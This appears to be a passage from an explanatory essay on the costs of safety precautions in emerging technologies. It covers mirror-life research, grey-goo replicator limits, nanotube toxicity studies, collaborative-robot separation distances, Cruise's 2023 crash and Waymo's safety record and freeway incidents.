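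Other scientists would allow more than Zhu's ribosome. At the first Japanese symposium, in September 2025, most participants saw nothing wrong with creating fragile, controlled mirror cells. The synthetic biologist Daisuke Kiga suggested allowing these cells but regulating the synthesis of mirror genes that could make them hardier. That would leave one barrier between a harmless cell and a dangerous one, which Adamala and colleagues want to avoid. Another participant said that a mirror system for making proteins outside cells might provide many of the benefits without creating an organism.

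### What has stopped, and who would notice if it had not

In mid-2025, two people who had co-written the *Science* paper said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research to create mirror bacteria had halted. A year later, Ireland also knew of no active project (*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, 2026), though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such work, some of it as recently as 2019.

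Some researchers still see mirror life as a goal. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed a widely used system for making proteins outside cells, told the September 2025 symposium that he considered it one of the goals of synthetic cell research. He thought the work should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. Kalra and colleagues also report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

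The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have ruled out funding work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

Nobody can measure the delay in months, because the work had no schedule. Work on the main components continues, including Zhu's ribosome and ordinary synthetic cells, so researchers who changed their minds in ten years would start further ahead than they were in 2024. Researchers have so far given up a few research programmes and, if Adamala and colleagues are right that chemists can make the same drugs by other means, little medicine.

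Continued work on mirror cells would be hard to spot because most of the steps towards making one also have legitimate uses. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that funders and academic publishers should enforce the rules because scientists depend on both for their careers. But she suspects that some researchers kept working during the gain-of-function funding pause, since many papers appeared as soon as it ended. Funders and publishers also have no power over a privately funded laboratory that does not want to publish.

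A test for mirror organisms in the environment, such as the optical one proposed in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, would work only after somebody had made such an organism. Monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and of short mirror strands, as Adamala and colleagues suggest, could give an earlier warning. A very large order would be suspicious today, but less so if companies start storing data in mirror DNA, another of Zhu's ideas.

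## Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines and nanomaterial safety

Like a mirror bacterium, a molecular assembler is hypothetical and might copy itself beyond anyone's control. The scientists who stopped working towards mirror bacteria knew roughly which steps would produce one, but chemists have disputed whether an assembler can be built at all.

K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for what assemblers would do. The word later came to cover the more ordinary use of very small particles and structures in products such as cosmetics, fabrics and computer memory. The two have little in common except scale. Assemblers raised the fear that machines would copy themselves uncontrollably, while the safety questions about nanomaterials concern what happens when people inhale the particles.

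### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine smaller than a living cell, with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors would bring molecules to the arm, which would follow instructions on a tape to press each one into place, bonding it to the unfinished structure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his estimate of how fast such a machine could copy itself. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a complete replicator, including a simple computer, and assumed it could place a million atoms a second. One copy would therefore take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes to replicate under good conditions.

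Each copy then makes copies of its own, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which would produce about 69 billion machines (2^36). If all their atoms were carbon, they would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams, little enough to overlook easily. A little over eight hours later, the population would weigh a tonne.

This calculation assumes a bottle of chemicals that never runs out. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might also spread outdoors and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo. But a replicator in the wild would have to find materials and energy and shed heat.

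### How fast grey goo could spread

Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), soon after Joy's essay appeared. He began with a replicator even faster than Drexler's. A machine designed only to copy itself might contain just 70 million atoms and take 100 seconds to make a copy. If nothing else limited their spread, such machines could convert the living world into copies of themselves in about two hours.

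Distance is a weak limit on how fast self-replicating machines could spread. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours. Scarce elements matter more, because published designs for nanomachines contain far more sulphur than living things or rocks do. A replicator might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it gathered enough sulphur, although a better design could reduce the amount it needs.

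Heat is the strictest limit on how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Freitas puts the mass of all living things at 5 × 10^15 kilograms and assumes that rebuilding matter into replicators releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram, for a total of 5 × 10^23 joules. An Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it does now. Releasing the energy at that rate would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, so an outbreak that warmed the planet by only 4°C would last about 20 months. One that finished in two weeks would raise the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water.

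The heat would also give people some warning. In one of Freitas's examples, the replicators have to slow down after converting only 0.001 percent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

However, this limit depends on how much waste heat the machines are assumed to release. Drexler thought that a very efficient assembler might release a thousandth as much heat, so the last doubling could take well under an hour without boiling the oceans. Freitas replies that nobody has a design for such a machine and that one able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be inefficient.

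Freitas's most worrying case is airborne replicators that need no food. They might build themselves from carbon dioxide, using sunlight for energy, until they blocked out the sun. Starting from a single machine, this could take two days, with only three and a half hours between the first 1 percent of dimming and complete darkness. Dust monitors might detect them earlier, but Freitas's remedy, a fleet of defensive nanomachines dropped from a million sites, would work only if somebody had already built it. He shows that a defender would probably have time to respond to most outbreaks, but this is less reassuring if the replicators are built before the defences.

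Freitas considered an accidental outbreak highly unlikely, because a machine that could live off the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to design. He still wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. It would allow computer simulations and also biological research, which the NIH guidelines already covered. He also called for long-term research on defences and for satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots.

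### Rules for machines that nobody had built

In February 1999, a dozen people, including Drexler, met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for assemblers. The version that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 contains the ban on replication in the wild that Kurzweil endorsed. Besides copying instructions sent from outside, which he also favoured, it suggests other safeguards:

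- Replicators could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- Designers could program them to stop working on a fixed date.
- Encryption could scramble the whole blueprint if a single copying error occurred.

The last of these is meant to keep the machines from evolving. When a bacterium miscopies a gene, its offspring often still work, and a few do better than their parent. If every copying error made a machine's blueprint useless, there would be no working variants for natural selection to act on.

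The drafters cited the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as proof that scientists can prepare for a danger in advance, and the artificial vitamin is a safeguard similar to the weakened bacteria of the 1970s. But the biologists had experiments ready to run, and some had to wait years because of the NIH guidelines. In 2000 nobody was waiting for permission to start an assembler project, so the Foresight guidelines delayed nothing. Even so, the nanotechnology industry did not welcome them. Jacobstein (2006) admits in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

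The rules also protect much better against accidents than against malice. Someone who wanted a dangerous replicator could build it without the dependence on a vitamin or the expiry date, and biologists fear that somebody might leave similar safeguards out of a mirror bacterium. Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most such controls. The drafters did not endorse a treaty, partly because they worried, as More did, that only the responsible would obey a ban.

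### A factory with nothing to escape

Four years later, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper on what they called safe exponential manufacturing that the dangerous machine was unnecessary. They proposed a factory of specialised tools, each fixed in place and doing one job. The smallest tools would join molecules into tiny blocks, and larger ones would join the blocks into bigger parts until the product was finished. A tool removed from the factory would be inert, and Jacobstein compared it to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

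Such a factory could still multiply, because it could build another factory. If each factory built one copy a day, one would become 1,024 in ten days. But growth would stop if the owners didn't supply each new factory with power, raw materials and instructions.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called this approach simpler and more efficient than using machines that replicate themselves. A free-living replicator must carry equipment to find food, extract energy from it and store a complete blueprint. A factory gets its materials, energy and instructions from outside, so more of its machinery can go into making things. If he is right, the safer design doesn't reduce output, and the safety tax on avoiding grey goo is zero or negative.

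This comparison is between two designs on paper, but the reasoning is plausible, since ordinary factories don't gather their own raw materials either. Deliberate misuse would still be a danger, because a factory that could make almost any mechanical device cheaply could also make weapons in large quantities. Preventing that would mean restricting some products or buyers, and the owners would lose those sales.

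### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought the whole discussion rested on a mistake about chemistry. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need "magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need a finger for each. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

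Drexler and Smalley debated this in four letters, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published together. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports Drexler's reply that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. He said an assembler would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and their atoms would stay attached to their neighbours without further help. Enzymes and ribosomes, he pointed out, work without such fingers.

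In response to this comparison, Smalley argued that enzymes work in water and that life's chemistry cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that used enzymes could therefore build little besides biological materials, while one that did not would require Drexler to explain a new kind of chemistry that worked without water.

Drexler answered that machines would do the work that water and random motion do in a cell. Conveyors would deliver the molecules, and holding them precisely would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not react. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer would choose a different reaction. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually not be the desired one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very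 short list".

By the end of the debate, Smalley had granted that mechanical positioning would produce some reaction, so Drexler no longer needed to show that it could work at all. They still disagreed about how many reactions it could produce reliably, which only experiments can settle. A machine with thousands of different parts would need more than a few reliable reactions, and Drexler relied on theoretical calculations for the rest.

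Both men also had practical reasons to care about the answer. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology and worried that frightening stories would turn the public against it. Drexler complained that the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American work on them. If he was right, fear of a backlash may have reduced research on assemblers, even though no safety rule restricted it. It is hard to say by how much, because Smalley's scientific objections could also have put sponsors off.

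### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

Researchers now tend to call the goal atomically precise manufacturing, and it is still far from use in factories. The U.S. Department of Energy has supported one modest project, an attempt to sharpen a microscope's tip to a perfect crystal by removing unwanted atoms one at a time. The tip moves around a reactive molecule fixed to a surface, and the molecule bonds to an atom and pulls it off.

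In a more striking result from 2026, researchers added atoms instead of removing them. They stripped hydrogen from chosen spots on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, then brought those spots up to molecules that each transferred a pair of carbon atoms to the surface. They could place the pairs in a pattern or join them into a short carbon chain. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, treats this as a step forward, but not yet a molecular assembler.

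The experiment supports Drexler on one point, because the researchers placed carbon where they wanted it on surfaces in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. However, it adds only one reaction to Smalley's short list. According to *Teaching Atoms to Bond*, most of the work took place at 4 kelvin (−269°C), and manufacturing at room temperature will need new tools.

Speed is another obstacle. Drexler's replicator would place a million atoms a second. At one atom a minute, a machine with a billion atoms would take about 1,900 years to build. Automation may speed this up. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Nothing in these experiments copies itself, and a microscope in a vacuum chamber cannot draw materials or energy from the biosphere.

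### What nanomaterial safety research cost

The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and almost all of the money went to materials and devices unrelated to assemblers. Their risks were more familiar than those of assemblers. According to Jacobstein, the main concerns are that people might inhale nanoparticles or absorb them through the skin, and that some particles might cross the blood-brain barrier. Existing safety laws covered dust and chemicals but did not account for how a substance's properties can change at the nanoscale.

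Some campaigners wanted nanotechnology research to stop until scientists understood the risks. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) reports that the ETC Group called for a moratorium on all such research after learning of the larger dangers from Joy's essay. Governments instead funded safety research while development continued. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, explains that this approach had wide support because environmentalists feared pollution, consumer groups feared cancer, and businesses feared that the public would reject nanotechnology as Europeans had rejected GM crops.

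The initiative's budget reports show that little money went to health and environmental research. This research received about $35 million in 2005 and $38 million in 2006, just under 3 percent of the total in each year. It received $48 million in 2007 (3.4 percent), then $68 million in 2008 and $75 million in 2009 (4.4 percent in both). Even these figures overstated spending on risk research. Congress's auditors found that about 18 percent of the 2006 money had gone to projects that were not mainly about risk.

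Over the five years, safety research took less than 4 percent of about $7.2 billion in federal funding. If all of that money had gone to other nanotechnology research, and if progress were proportional to spending, the field would have done its five years' work about two months sooner. This is a rough estimate of the delay to federally funded research, and it leaves out what companies spent testing their own products.

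Critics complained that the government was spending too little and without a plan. In November 2006, the physicist Andrew Maynard and 13 colleagues set out a research agenda in *Nature* with five goals and a deadline for each. They called for a coordinated research programme within a year, ways to assess a nanomaterial over its whole life, from factory to waste, within five years, and models that could predict harm within ten. They also wanted instruments to measure exposure through air and water within three to ten years, and reliable toxicity tests within five to fifteen.

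Given these deadlines, a moratorium until reliable toxicity tests were available might have kept companies from selling anything new until 2021. Under Maynard's agenda they could keep selling while the research went on, but workers and customers would be exposed to any risks that the tests had not yet found.

### The nanotube study

Carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tiny cylinders, were an obvious candidate for such a risk. They are very strong and conduct electricity, but some are also long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. Inhaled asbestos can reach the lining around the lungs, where the body cannot easily clear long fibres, and can cause a cancer called mesothelioma decades later.

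In 2008, a team that included Maynard and was led by Ken Donaldson at the University of Edinburgh tested the resemblance in mice. The researchers injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavity, which has a similar lining. Some mice received long nanotubes and others received short or tangled ones. For comparison, other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or non-fibrous carbon particles. The team examined the mice after a day and after a week.

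The long nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like clumps of cells called granulomas, much as the long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes had little effect. Since all the nanotubes were carbon, the danger seemed to come from their length and shape.

The study lasted only a week, so it did not show that nanotubes cause cancer. Injection also bypassed the lungs, so the result could not show whether workers would inhale enough long nanotubes, or whether these would reach the lining. But manufacturers could use the result to choose short or tangled nanotubes where these worked as well, and to protect workers more carefully where only long ones would do. Halting all nanotube production would have meant losing the less harmful kinds too.

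### Whether safety work slowed the products

Safety research of this kind probably did little to delay commercial use, but confusion about what counted as risky may have delayed it more. Sutcliffe, in *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, blames the habit of treating "nano" as a single category. Regulators commonly define a nanomaterial as one with features below 100 nanometres, and she calls this cut-off a remarkably poor predictor of danger. The mouse study supports her, because the longer nanotubes were more harmful. A Greenpeace campaigner told her that the preoccupation with the label had probably set the effort to identify dangerous materials back ten years. That figure does not measure delay to products.

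The industry's publicity contributed to the problem. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, argues that promoters attracted investment by promising "unique phenomena" at the nanoscale, and that this promise challenged regulatory practice. If a material behaves in an entirely new way, regulators have less reason to rely on what they know about its ordinary version. He suggests that biotechnology companies had an easier time with their regulators because both had learned the same biology.

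It is harder to show that the safety work protected sales. Companies at first advertised nanotechnology on their packaging, and customers bought the products. Many companies later removed the word because they expected a backlash. When the European Union required cosmetics to carry a nano label in 2013, sales apparently did not change. A consultation for the German government found that most of the aversion to nanotechnology was among experts and academics. If the public was never close to rejecting nanotechnology, there was little risk to sales for safety research to reduce. But people may have been calm partly because they believed that somebody was checking whether the products were safe.

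### Maynard's explanation and a simpler one

Maynard gives the safety work, and the public discussion around it, much more credit. In an article for The Conversation urging AI developers to follow nanotechnology's example, he and a co-author recall that the field faced protests in its early years and that extremists bombed researchers. The field responded by bringing in activists, social scientists and other outsiders, and a 2003 law committed the US government to consulting widely. Maynard and his co-author believe these efforts laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive.

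Maynard helped to lead this work, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of its effects. A simpler explanation is that nobody built a self-replicating assembler, the most frightening capability, so there was no accident to turn the public against the field. Nobody built one because of obstacles in chemistry, not because of consultation.

The simpler explanation is convincing for grey goo but not for nanomaterials, which did arrive and some of which look dangerous. Maynard's account has some support for nanomaterials. Fear of repeating the GM crop controversy helped persuade businesses to accept safety research, which identified a hazard that manufacturers could avoid. However, toxicologists found that hazard in experiments using mice and asbestos samples, and they could have done so without broad public engagement.

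The comparison with GM crops also involves only two technologies, which differ in many ways besides how early their developers consulted the public. Better evidence would come from comparing countries that sold similar nanomaterials but consulted the public to different degrees. If sales and regulation followed a similar course in all of them, engagement probably mattered less than Maynard believes.

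## Robots near people: factory robots and driverless cars

The danger from a robot is obvious, because a heavy moving machine may hit somebody, whereas toxicologists had to discover how carbon nanotubes might hurt people. Engineers can calculate how slowly a factory robot must move to avoid hitting anyone, which makes part of its safety tax unusually easy to measure. Driverless cars are also robots, but they move in traffic among the public, and their safety depends on how well their software recognises what is happening around them.

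### The distance a robot needs to stop

Factories traditionally put robots behind fences. A collaborative robot shares its workspace with people, so it needs another way to avoid hitting them. One common method is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a typical arrangement with three zones. The robot works at full speed while a person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they reach the red zone.

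The size of the zones depends on the protective distance, the shortest allowed gap between a person and any dangerous moving part. The formula for this distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and is now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. The 2011 edition dealt mainly with mechanical hazards, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), while the new one also covers cybersecurity and treats distance monitoring as a safety function in its own right.

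For a robot that moves at a steady speed until it brakes, the protective distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + A

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. B is the distance it travels while braking. A is an allowance for errors in measuring positions and for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

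Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person could walk 0.64 metres in that time. The robot would travel 0.1 metres before it reacted and 0.15 metres while braking evenly. Adding allowances of 0.2 metres gives a protective distance of 1.09 metres. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot would take 0.15 seconds to brake, and the protective distance would fall to 0.69 metres.

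Better equipment can achieve a similar reduction without slowing the robot down:

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping time (s) | Protective distance (m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Half the speed | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Reacts twice as fast | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Brakes twice as hard | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Both improvements, higher speed | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.09 |

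With both improvements, the robot could move almost twice as fast as the original and keep the same protective distance. Braking matters more than reaction time in this example because the person covers most of that distance, walking until the robot has stopped.

Real robots vary widely in how much distance they need from people. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop, long enough for a person to walk 0.85 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 0.236 metres, before allowances for the sensors, for a UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second. This assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 5 centimetres. An arm that braked evenly from that speed would travel 25 centimetres in that time, which raises the total to a more realistic 0.44 metres.

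### When the robot may touch someone

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact as long as it is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the limit depends on the part of the body. If F is the greatest permissible force and k the stiffness of that body part, the collision may transfer at most F²/2k of energy. The robot's top speed is then

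v = F / √(k × m)

where m combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body).

For example, a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 150 newtons has an energy limit of 0.15 joules. If the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and the robot has one of 10 kilograms, the robot can move at up to 0.73 metres per second. Padding that halved the effective stiffness would raise this to about 1 metre per second, so a softer robot could move faster within the same force limit.

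### What the limits cost in production

Engineers usually design the protective zone for the worst case, regardless of where the operator normally stands. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) recorded operators' positions over several shifts at two companies and used the resulting map to redraw the zones. The protected area shrank by about 17 percent, and productivity rose by 9 percent. If the smaller zones caused the whole increase, the old ones had kept output at least 8 percent below what the cells could have achieved. The total loss from safety measures was presumably larger, since the robots still had to slow down for people.

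A map of where people usually stand can't show where somebody might step in an emergency, so the software only suggests a zone, and engineers review it as part of their risk assessment. Two cells are also too few to give a typical figure for industry.

Robots also lose time by stopping when they don't need to. Ordinary monitoring assumes that a person will keep moving at the same speed, even if they are already slowing down. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, also measured people's acceleration to predict how close they would come during the robot's longest possible stop. In tests on a UR10e arm, the robot strayed 63 percent less from its planned path with the better of their two methods than with the other. This figure compares two new methods, so it doesn't measure how much production a factory would gain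 by replacing its present system.

Both approaches lower the safety tax by replacing a cautious assumption with a measurement. A factory could use the same information to prevent more injuries while running at its old speed, but the two companies used it to increase output. This is a mild form of risk compensation, which is defensible if the old zones were larger than necessary.

### Humanoids that fall when the power goes off

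Stopping a robot arm that is bolted to the floor makes it safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so an emergency stop could make the robot fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect.

Existing standards do not resolve this problem. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of robots that move around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. A third standard, for service robots, does not apply in factories. ISO is drafting a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and other self-balancing robots, and a committee was still reviewing the draft in mid-2026. It will apply only to workplaces that restrict public access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes or shops.

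Keeping humanoids at a distance from people also defeats much of their purpose. Melonee Wise, a robotics executive, points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that mobile warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while a humanoid is valuable because it touches things. Force limits would allow some contact, but they do not protect someone the robot falls on. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres releases about 530 joules, more than 3,000 times the energy limit in the hand example. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but even a small part could be dangerous.

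According to The Robot Report, a group working on humanoid standards wants agreed ways to measure stability, rules for how a robot should behave when it falls, and guidelines to help people understand what it is about to do. In the meantime, a factory can keep its humanoids away from people. This makes them safer, but it also means they can't work alongside staff, and measuring their speed would not show that loss.

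### The end of Cruise

A driverless car cannot keep a protective distance from everyone, because pedestrians often stand within a metre or two of its lane. It has to predict what they will do and respond sensibly when something unexpected happens.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car braked to a stop but then started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is often a sensible precaution after a crash, but the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car.

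Cruise's account to the authorities did as much damage as the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company had shown its officials video of the first stop but not of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later reported that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging, relying on the video to show it.

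The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. GM had spent far more than this on Cruise, over $10 billion by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi programme.

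There is little evidence that Cruise's cars crashed more often than those of Waymo, its main rival. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They judged that the Cruise car may have been the main cause in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police. For Waymo, the figure was 10 of 64. The difference could easily be chance, and Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate.

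### Waymo's sixteen years to the freeway

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The company had been aiming for freeways from the start, but its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Passengers could not take driverless freeway rides until November 2025.

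The expansion was slow at first and then very fast. Waymo's cars covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Their total for all cities was about 50 million miles by the end of 2024 and 271 million eighteen months later.

### How Waymo builds its human baseline

Waymo compares its crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on similar streets. It bases the estimate on police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. Crashes are more frequent in some parts of a city, so the company gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

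The calculation counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the right comparison for Waymo's fleet because its crashes are mostly with other people's cars.

Waymo also corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent.

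The resulting human baseline is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo's rate is 82 percent lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over 271 million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injury or death, and its rate for those is 95 percent below the human rate.

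#### A disagreement about San Francisco

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. However, the overall crash rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

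The two studies can also be used to check Waymo's baseline. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Its last column shows the rates Teoh and colleagues calculated, adjusted using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's baseline | Teoh and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
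| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree almost exactly, but Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is more than three times the corrected rate. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its estimate towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but as a result San Francisco supplies more than half of the human crashes in its comparison. With the lower San Francisco rate, the overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 71 percent, which is still large.

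#### Drunk drivers, old cars and empty seats

Automatic emergency braking could explain only a small part of Waymo's lower crash rate. Some critics say the comparison flatters Waymo because ordinary traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the result mostly demonstrates the value of such braking. But it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these make up a quarter of all crashes, so it could reduce crashes by about 12 percent. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo also had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars in general.

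The point about distracted and drunk drivers is harder to answer, because many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or a ride-hailing car, whose driver may be more careful than average. Waymo says no suitable public data exist for those drivers, so nobody knows how its safety compares with that of its most direct competitors.

Empty cars also lower the injury count. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. If crashes of empty cars had led to injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 40 percent higher, but still roughly two-thirds lower than the human rate.

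Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, 271 million miles on city streets would include about six fatal crashes, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, where its most serious recent problems occurred.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane near San Francisco (dates from The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, 2026), and resumed freeway rides in July. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, which Waymo can install without asking customers to bring in their cars.

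Despite the fix, cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times from 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on freeways, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November.

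On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities the same day but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

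Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA was also investigating whether a software update in late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations under investigation happened after that update.

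None of the freeway incursions hurt anybody, so they would not have raised Waymo's injury rate even if the rate had included freeways. This is a weakness of judging safety by injuries alone. There were at least 24 incidents from April to November. If each had a 5 percent chance of injuring somebody, there would still be a 29 percent chance that nobody was hurt in any of the 24. The DMV was therefore right not to take the lack of injuries as proof that the cars were safe around road workers.

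These pauses have stopped freeway service for roughly two to three of its first thirteen months. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer or are no longer practical, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* adds that the cost of a ride relative to Uber or Lyft could change. But Waymo could continue operating on city streets, where it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

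### Did caution win the market?

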